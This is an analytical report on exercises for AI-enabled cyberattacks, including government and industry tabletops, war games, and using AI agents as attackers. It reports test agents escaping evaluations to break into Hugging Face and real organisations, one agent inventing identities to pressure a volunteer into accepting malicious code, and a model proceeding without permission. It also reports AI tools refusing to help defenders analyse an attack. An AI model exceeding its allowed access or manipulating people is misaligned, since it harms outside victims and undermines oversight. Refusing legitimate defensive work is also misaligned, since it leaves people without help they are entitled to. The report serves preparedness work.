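CISA did not disclose at the time what incident the exercise simulated. One of its officials said only that it explored "threats we are seeing now", according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, a notice from the water industry's security network, WaterISAC, reports that CISA later published the scenario document players had used. The document has three modules, which follow an attack on an AI-enabled system in stages. Players had to explain how they would respond and what they would tell each other. Other organisations can now run the same scenario, but the document does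 not show how well the original players answered.

The exercise covered three modules in four hours with 50 people. With equal speaking time, each person would have had less than five minutes. That is enough to find out who handles AI incidents at another organisation, but not to work through a difficult investigation.

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists four objectives, which include exploring opportunities to share information and examining how companies respond to an incident. As with Cyber Storm, none has a measurable target. All ten companies quoted in CISA's press release praised the exercise, and none mentioned a weakness it had exposed. The release came out the day after the exercise, which was too early for proper findings. But several of the companies, including HiddenLayer and Protect AI, sell security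 for AI systems, and a government exercise on attacks against AI is good publicity for them.

In a second exercise, CISA had companies that were building AI into critical infrastructure try out a draft playbook for sharing information about AI incidents. CISA has published the scenario from the first exercise but not the second. This is unfortunate, because the second exercise tested a specific document, and outsiders who knew where players had struggled could have compared the draft with the final version.

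### What counts as an AI incident?

CISA published the playbook in January 2025. It is voluntary guidance on what companies should tell the agency about an AI incident and what the agency will do with the information. It defines an incident as an event that unlawfully endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, other systems it enables or creates, or the information stored on any of them.

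At a workshop in May 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted this as its working definition of an attack on AI. But Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, their slides for the workshop, added another category for harm that results from using AI or from its malfunctioning:

| | Attacks on AI | Harm caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI system | It is the target | It is the means or the cause |
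| Examples | Stealing a model, corrupting its training data, tricking it with hidden instructions | Helping someone make a bioweapon, running a state's cyberattacks, failing in critical infrastructure |
| NIST's plan | Update existing cybersecurity guidance | Write recommendations for misuse and malfunction |

The 2024 exercises dealt with attacks on AI, but some of the most prominent incidents of 2026 mainly involved attacks carried out by or with AI. In July, OpenAI revealed that models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike said someone in China had probably used AI agents to hack South Korean banks.

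The Hugging Face breach would be a good test of whether the 2024 work helped, because OpenAI took part in the first exercise. Investigators could ask whether OpenAI's staff knew whom to call at CISA, how quickly they called and whether anyone opened the playbook. There appears to be no public answer to these questions, and no public record of another exercise that tested the playbook. NIST's reuse of the definition is the clearest sign that the playbook has had a lasting effect, but the playbook is not among the seven existing resources that the slides list for the workshop to examine.

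A shared definition is still useful. If a bank and an AI company define "incident" differently, one may wait for a report that the other does not think it has to send. The contacts people made in Reston may be less durable because of the staff cuts at CISA.

### The Army asks its suppliers

*Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes AI TTX 2.0, a half-day exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. Fourteen senior cybersecurity executives attended, from companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. In the scenario, an adversary uses AI to attack Army networks continuously during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific, adapting faster than human defenders can respond.

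The executives had to identify existing AI tools that could give the defenders a "decisive advantage". They also discussed the weaknesses created by old, mismatched systems and policies that might slow AI adoption.

The Army reported few results. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, came away with 19 points for reflection and improvement, none of which was a specific product. The Army also intended to pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days. It did not publish the points or name any tools it had chosen.

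The event is not independent evidence that the Army needs AI to defend its networks. The scenario assumed that people would be too slow, and the organisers asked for AI tools and invited companies that sell them. The Army was not neutral either, because it described the exercise as an effort to speed up the adoption of AI agents for cyber defence. A company could have said that the Army should first replace its oldest computers, but that would not quite have answered the request that might lead to a contract.

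An exercise of this kind is closer to market research than to a test of readiness. Its predecessor in September 2025 brought together about 15 chief executives and launched a programme to put AI into frontline units, budgeting and supply chains. The conclusion could still be right, since software can attack faster than people can read alerts, and the companies know better than most officials what their tools can do. Eubank's remark that his list contained no products is also mildly reassuring.

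Eubank more usefully distinguished human speed and machine speed from "organizational speed". A tool that can isolate an infected network in a second is of little use if an officer needs an hour to get permission to run it. The Army could measure that delay in an exercise with its own staff, without buying anything. It could then test the pilot tools on a closed network and compare how long defenders take to stop the same attack with and without each one.

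### Two war games about Taiwan

On 21 July 2026, members of two House committees played a war game that the think tank CSIS designed. The players included three Republicans and two Democrats, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). They acted as US officials in summer 2027, in a scenario where a huge Chinese military exercise had in effect cut Taiwan off and hackers were threatening the ports and railways that American forces would need.

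CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes its game in unusual detail. An AI agent, also called Red Kraken, was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, and played Beijing. Each side spread a limited number of tokens over ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI or data, such as logistics software and misinformation. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens on it than its opponent.

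| Move | US players | Red Kraken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread their defences widely | Concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days |
| 2 | Protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed | Attacked ports again, along with logistics software and IT suppliers |
| 3 | Continued to defend many targets | Attacked the undefended AI software that forecasts demand and routes cargo |

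CSIS concludes that an adaptive agent made the game more realistic, and that China could delay American forces by disrupting a few ports and corrupting the data that planners rely on. The second conclusion is plausible and deserves attention, but the game's rules made it very likely that an attacker would find a gap. CSIS does not give the number of tokens, so suppose each side had 20. However the defenders place theirs, the four weakest of the ten targets hold at most eight tokens in total. An attacker who can see the defences needs to match those tokens and add three more per target, which takes at most 20, so the attacker can always win at least four targets.

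CSIS's account suggests that Red Kraken responded to the American moves. That is fairly realistic, because real defenders also have to commit before an attack and cannot protect everything. But the result is not good evidence about the skill of the players or the agent, because an attacker following the simple rule "attack whatever is least protected" would have found the same kind of gap.

CSIS also says the game showed how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing. It notes that the attack on the ports resembled the work of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group. But an agent trained on past Chinese operations should produce attacks that resemble them, and the game could not show whether Beijing would behave the same way in 2027. CSIS has an interest in the method's success, because it recommends that Congress pay for more games with AI agents and work with "nonpartisan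 think tanks like CSIS".

The committees wanted to know what it would mean for China to obtain AI as capable as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at hacking. Answering that would require playing the game with and without such an AI and comparing the damage. CSIS describes only one game, and many of its attacks, such as those using stolen passwords, do not need an advanced model.

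Players drew some of their lessons from outside the game. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) quotes Michael McCaul, the Republican who led the members' participation, as saying afterwards that Taiwan was poorly prepared for a cyberattack. He may be right, but the game's ten targets were parts of the American transport system. The same press release quotes him both as saying that China is "no longer months behind us" in AI and as telling players that it was three to five months behind. The size of that gap matters a great deal to the scenario, but the game cannot establish it because it was assumed from the start.

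*Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on another exercise in October. The exercise's organisers said Washington should prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taipei without starting an open war. That advice would be sensible whether or not the attackers used AI.

### Banks and AI companies

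Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026, and large banks were among its early testers. G7 finance ministers meeting in Paris on 19 May agreed to exchange more information in light of models such as Mythos, according to Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026).

The G7 already had a series of exercises to build on. In sessions this year, finance ministries, central banks and supervisors practised responding to a large cyberattack on all the G7 countries (Bank of Canada, 2026). The sessions tested improvements prompted by earlier simulations, including one in 2024. This kind of follow-up is good practice, and Cyber Storm's public reports do not show CISA doing it. In the U.S. Treasury's (2026) announcement of the exercise, Clare Lombardelli of the Bank of England said that a coordinated response is essential because attacks can cross borders.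 Her argument applies equally to attacks with and without AI.

In October, the G7 ministers and central bank governors went further and decided at their meeting in Bangkok to hold joint exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks (Colliander, 2026, *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*). *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) describes them as tabletop drills. Such drills could show whether seven governments would agree on when to close a market or what to tell depositors, but not whether a bank can restore its records after an attack, which is closer to what worries supervisors. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. A senior executive at a large European bank also feared major damage to the financial system within six months, which would leave little time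 to plan an exercise, hold it and fix the problems it reveals.

*Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026) reports that American banks are making their own plans for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. The plans cover how to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep operating during a large attack. Mills notes that banks are required to do such planning, so it does not necessarily mean that they expect the worst. The article describes no exercises that tested the plans.

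Banks also face a risk from their customers' AI agents. Some customers have given agents their passwords, and an economist has suggested that agents could start a bank run by moving many households' savings into accounts that pay more interest. This could happen without an attacker, since each agent might be doing what its owner wanted. A tabletop exercise could establish who has the authority to slow the withdrawals, but a bank would need to simulate the transfers using its own data to estimate how fast the money would leave.

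The AI company rehearsals that Curi reported instead concern how the public and Washington might turn on the industry after a catastrophe. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) adds that the event they have in mind is most likely a cyberattack that knocks out a service such as banking or the internet. These rehearsals are a reasonable way to prepare for angry customers and new laws, but they start after the harm has happened, so they provide no evidence that a company could limit it. Mills found it unclear how far the federal government had planned for a crisis that combined the banks' problems with the AI companies'.

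### How much can an outsider check?

The organisers of the three American exercises with the most public detail disclosed different things:

| Exercise | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2024 | Objectives, many participants, the first scenario and the final playbook | The second scenario and how players performed |
| Army, April 2026 | An outline of the scenario and the number of lessons | The 19 lessons and the choice of pilots |
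| CSIS, July 2026 | The scoring rule, an outline of each move and the recommendations | The number of tokens, where players put them and what they discussed |

CSIS disclosed the most about how its game was played, so outsiders can criticise it in detail. CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026) announced that only the opening statements would be open to the public. Reporters then left the room so that members could speak candidly. Candour is a good reason to keep the conversation private, but not to withhold the token counts. The Army has a better reason for secrecy, since a list of weaknesses in its networks would help an attacker, but it could still say how many of the 19 points it has acted on.

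Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their results private. An AI company that took 12 hours to notice the misuse of its model would not want customers to know, and it might stop attending exercises if CISA published the figure. CISA could instead publish the range and median of detection times for all the companies in an exercise, without naming them. A lower median on the same task the next year would be evidence of progress.

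A bank and an AI company could start with a small test. The bank would report a simulated attack by an AI agent at an unannounced time, and both would record how long the company took to find the account behind it and cut off access. The bank should also have to show that it could cope with an agent the company cannot shut off. In the hack on the South Korean banks, according to CrowdStrike, the attacker had probably used Anthropic's Claude Code together with an agent developed in China. Anthropic can close an account, but that might not stop the other agent.

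## Simulating attackers that are fast, adaptive and new

An AI attacker could act hundreds of times while the players are still discussing its first move. It could also change course when they block it, or do something the exercise's writers had not anticipated. Organisers have mostly avoided these difficulties by having a script or a person play the AI. In 2026, AI agents became good enough at breaking into practice networks to play the attacker themselves, which makes exercises more realistic but also riskier to run.

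### 168 moves between decisions

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise has a week between its two turns. An AI attacker that needed an hour to try something, see the result and choose its next step would complete 168 of these cycles between the players' first and second decisions. A human team that needed a day for each cycle would complete seven.

The difference matters most when a single attempt is unlikely to succeed. If each cycle had an independent 2 percent chance of getting into a network, and the defenders changed nothing, the human team would have a 13 percent chance of getting in during the week and the AI attacker would have a 97 percent chance. In a turn-based exercise, the scriptwriter decides the outcome of that week, so players don't learn whether they could have stopped the attack on the first evening.

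Even an hour may be too slow. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's model needed a median of 15.4 hours to break into a well-protected practice network, and 5 hours and 18 minutes at its fastest. At the median speed, it could complete ten consecutive break-ins in a week.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face over a single weekend. Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* reports that the defenders later reviewed more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, or about four a minute if spread over three days. By comparison, the control team in Cyber Storm VIII released about 2,650 scripted injects in three days, across some 200 organisations. One inject can summarise thousands of actions, but a player who receives a summary does not have to find the pattern in those actions.

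Governments may also hear about an AI incident late. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists several reporting deadlines for AI developers. The last column converts these deadlines into hourly cycles.

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | Attack cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 |
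| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 48 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | 72 |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | 120 |

An exercise that begins with a full briefing for ministers leaves out the time the law allows companies before they must report. Companies can report sooner, and most would probably call for help in a disaster.

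### Three ways to deal with speed

Organisers can let software attack a closed network at its own pace while staff defend it from their usual posts, so nobody has to guess how the attack would have unfolded. But four hours of real-time play cover only four hours of a crisis, and ministers will not take part for a week. Real-time play is best suited to the technicians and duty officers who would handle the first night of a crisis.

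Delegating decisions in advance lets responders act sooner. Some AI companies have adopted "if-then commitments", which state what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. These mostly concern how a company develops and releases models, but the same idea could apply to decisions that must be made within minutes. A power company could authorise its duty officer to disconnect, without further approval, any system that an AI agent has entered. Such a rule can cause harm if the alarm is false, and an attacker might trigger it deliberately to make the company shut down its own systems. An exercise should therefore include false alarms as well as attacks.

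The cheapest option is to measure how long people take to notice a problem, decide what to do and do it. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 shows why these three times should be measured separately. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that began acting against real people and organisations on 25 July, during a cybersecurity test. Staff noticed on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. An exercise that began with the alert would have given staff an excellent score but left out the three days before it.

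OpenAI's weak point was how its staff decided to respond to a warning. On 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents moving through the company's network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. Faster software would not have changed that judgement, but a rule agreed beforehand might have. Organisers should first measure how staff make such decisions, because the results show which ones are too slow or too uncertain to leave until an attack. They can then write rules for those decisions and test them in real-time play.

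### From scripts to AI opponents

Unlike scripted injects, human attackers with free play can respond to the defence, provided the organisers don't restrain them as they did in Millennium Challenge 2002. But skilled attackers are scarce, and they work at human speed.

The evidence that AI agents could take over this role is recent. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* gave half of its participants access to leading models from 2025, which generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed an entire attack. TechInformed quoted a report that fully autonomous attacks from start to finish "have not been reported", but that claim was out of date by July 2026.

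AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, which are practice networks that imitate those of real organisations. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Later results came quickly:

| Reported | Practice network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones, a weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview is the first model to complete the attack |
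| May 2026 | The Last Ones | A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower, previously unsolved | The newer Mythos Preview succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished; GPT-5.6 Sol fails every time |

Zero Energy is the most relevant to exercises because the agents had to find their own way in, as a human attacker with free play would. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers had not planted one. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

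The test was still easier than attacking a company that actively defends itself. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) notes that Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team, and neither people nor AI responded to the break-in. AISI had switched off an important Windows protection for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than intended. The results therefore show that agents can get through fixed defences, but not how well they adapt when defenders keep changing those defences.

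Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found limits. It reports average success of 100 percent in simulated network attacks but only 52 percent in evasion tests, and no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces a set of practice networks open to other researchers, reports that agents could complete a meaningful share of realistic attack tasks, including getting past some defences on individual machines.

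The best public evidence of adaptation comes from OpenAI's accident. The company blocked the routes that its agents had been using on 5 and 6 July and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, according to OpenAI, agents had started exploiting a different flaw, which got them onto the internet. A scripted attacker would have stopped at the first fix or ignored it.

Locked Shields has live defenders, some of them with AI tools, but its attackers are human. AISI's ranges lack live defenders, though AISI said in May that it planned to add active defences. An exercise with both AI attackers and live defenders would show whether a team can keep up with an opponent that responds to each repair.

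Using agents would also help keep scenarios from becoming outdated. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models could reliably complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. Cyber Storm VIII took about 15 months to prepare. If task length kept doubling at that rate, attackers would be able to handle tasks about nine times as long by the end of the planning as at the start. AISI warns that the trend is not a forecast, and newer models have already exceeded it.

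Organisers could therefore build the network early but choose the attacking model a week before the exercise. They could not then compare scores across years unless they also had some teams face an older model. They could also adjust the difficulty by changing the model's computing budget, because AISI found that agents got further with more computing and saw no plateau in the gains.

### Keeping AI attackers inside the exercise

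People who play attackers in an exercise know not to break into a real company when the exercise stalls, but AI agents have been less reliable. In AISI's July incident, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and one agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped.

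Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The models mostly assumed that the real systems were part of the exercise. In one case, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website. One model suspected that it was on the real internet but then convinced itself that it wasn't, while a newer one stopped when it realised that its target was real. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

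Realistic details make an exercise useful, but they also make it harder to tell real targets from invented ones. Organisers should at least check that no real organisation uses their fictional names, and should not rely on telling the agents that the network is closed.

Clear rules do make agents less likely to leave their task. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes AISI tests in which the model could attack simulated projects outside its task. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it. If those rates carried over to an exercise with 16 agents, one for each team in Locked Shields, the chance that at least one would leave its task would fall from 87 percent to 6 percent, which is still too high without technical barriers.

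In runs chosen because they were likely to cause trouble, the model tried to ask permission 81 percent of the time. But in 27 percent it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. An exercise therefore needs someone in the control team who can answer an agent's questions and stop it immediately. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its own incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute could resume most testing in October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

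### Language models as players and crowds

Language models can also play people. They could stand in for the public in exercises for senior officials, who discuss what to tell the public without any members of the public in the room.

For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) worked with a university's emergency team to simulate a graduation ceremony. The simulation grew to include 13,000 language-model agents moving through the crowd and passing on information in different emergencies. The team started with situations where it could check the results against real data, and gradually came to trust the simulations. It used them to improve volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure planning.

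The simulations were not predictions, and Li and colleagues warn that such models can reproduce stereotypes or make speculation look well founded. The method is most useful for finding questions, such as what happens if half the crowd never hears an announcement. Graduations take place every year, so planners can check at least the ordinary crowd movements in a simulation against real ones, but they have no similar record of how people behave after an AI attack on the banks.

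Using language models in place of human decision-makers is harder to justify. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with language models in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on many broad choices but differed significantly on particular actions, and could be more aggressive. The models' simulated discussions were unrealistically harmonious. Telling the models to play pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their decisions, which suggests that the models were poor substitutes for a cabinet whose members disagree.

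Those models are now old, and newer ones may behave more like experts. Organisers could check by running the same scenario with experts and with newer models before relying on the models. Until then, models are better suited to playing minor roles, such as journalists or worried customers, than the people whose judgement the exercise is meant to test.

### A grid for scenarios nobody has thought of

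A script contains only problems that its writers have imagined. AI attackers can surprise the organisers, but only within the network the organisers have built. If that network leaves out a hospital, the attackers cannot expose the hospital's weaknesses.

Scenario writers also tend to return to dangers they already worry about. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, by Isaak Mengesha and colleagues, notes that 12 of the 15 scenarios the US government once used for national planning involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues try to reduce this bias by choosing how scenarios will differ before writing any of them. They consider four classes of threat: AI-enabled cyberattacks, AI-enabled biological threats, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. For each class, they combine the answers to three questions. The eight combinations for cyberattacks are listed below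 with examples, all invented except the sixth, which has happened.

| | Does someone intend the harm? | Who has the capability? | Does a person approve the harmful action? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Few | Yes | A state's hackers approve each attack that their secret model proposes |
| 2 | Yes | Few | No | The same state lets its agents choose and attack targets |
| 3 | Yes | Many | Yes | Criminals use a downloadable model to plan thefts |
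| 4 | Yes | Many | No | Criminals release downloadable agents to steal on their own |
| 5 | No | Few | Yes | An engineer approves a faulty change that an AI company's unreleased model proposes |
| 6 | No | Few | No | Agents in an AI company's test break into another company |
| 7 | No | Many | Yes | Staff at thousands of firms approve the same faulty AI-written repair |
| 8 | No | Many | No | Widely used agents install that repair without asking |

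A planner who thinks of hackers first will probably write one of the top four. The grid makes the empty bottom half obvious.

Raters then assess what a government could do in each scenario. For the ability to cut off access to an AI model, they ask whether the scenario creates a need for it, how much it would help, whether the response would fail without it, how much harm it would do, and whether a competent government could improvise it in time. In scenario 6, cutting off the agents might end the crisis with little harm, but a government without the legal power to order it could not improvise. Cutting off access would achieve much less in scenario 4 because criminals could run their own copies of the model.

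In a pilot, giving institutions clear responsibility and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. When Mengesha and colleagues counted only measures that could decisively change a crisis, institutional mobilisation qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for cutting off deployed models. Coordination seems useful in almost every scenario but rarely sufficient on its own. Its broad usefulness is a sensible reason to assign a lead agency now, since doing so takes few resources.

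The numbers themselves deserve little weight. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and used its own members instead of a panel of outside experts. Four classes with eight scenarios each should give 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so some combinations are missing. Rating all 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios would require each rater to make 1,820 assessments, with up to five judgements in each.

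A more basic limit is that people still choose the questions. The cyberattack grid has no question about whether the defenders' own tools work, so it would not prompt anyone to write a scenario in which those tools fail. Yes-or-no answers also leave out important cases in between. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from Booz Allen, a consultancy that works on cyber defence, describes attacks in which people step in only at a few critical points. Such attacks fall between scenarios 3 and 4. The grid is a good check on a list of scenarios, but it cannot show that the list is complete.

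### Which features had exercises foreseen?

Exercise scenarios can be checked against the real incidents of 2025 and 2026. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign in which AI had done almost all the work. The Army held its exercise about an adaptive AI attacker the following April, after attacks of this kind had already begun.

Other organisers did better, at least in outline:

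| Feature of the Hugging Face intrusion | Earlier public exercise |
|---|---|
| AI agents attack without a person directing them | Robot Insurgency, from spring 2025 |
| Defenders do not know who is responsible | Robot Insurgency |
| An AI company may have lost control of its system | The Institute for Security and Technology's simulation, April 2025 |
| The attack starts in a safety test | None apparent |
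| Staff see a warning and let the test continue | None apparent |
| The defenders' AI tools refuse to help | None apparent |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that nobody had publicly identified the model until OpenAI came forward on 21 July. This supports the call by players in Robot Insurgency for faster ways to trace AI attacks. However, OpenAI volunteered that the model was its own, which a hostile state would not have done.

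Exercises missed problems that were more mundane and perhaps more useful to practise handling. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that safety filters blocked leading AI models from helping Hugging Face analyse the attack. The company switched to a Chinese open-weight model running on its own computers, and its AI tools reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. A tabletop exercise would have missed this problem, but an ordinary functional exercise could have exposed it if defenders had used their real tools on realistic attack data.

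Lawmakers also overlooked testing as a source of incidents. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes a US bill that would require AI companies to report certain serious events, but only those outside "structured testing". The draft bill is dated 13 July, the last day of the intrusion, which came from that kind of testing.

On-call staff made the most important decision in the case on 27 June. None of the exercises for cabinet-level players could have tested that decision, however accurate the scenario, because those staff did not take part. AI companies would learn more by sending their own night shift an ambiguous warning and recording whether anyone stops the run.

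Within a week in November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The failures looked like an attack, but the Associated Press reported that officials and companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between them. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to urgent repairs. Organisations have been rushing to make such repairs because AI keeps finding flaws in their software.

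Cyber exercises rarely prepare people to distinguish an attack from unrelated failures, because players know that the organisers have written an attack. A group that always suspects an enemy will look perceptive in every such exercise. To test whether it can tell the difference, organisers would sometimes have to present several alarming faults with separate causes and see whether the group disconnects a healthy network or accuses a foreign government.
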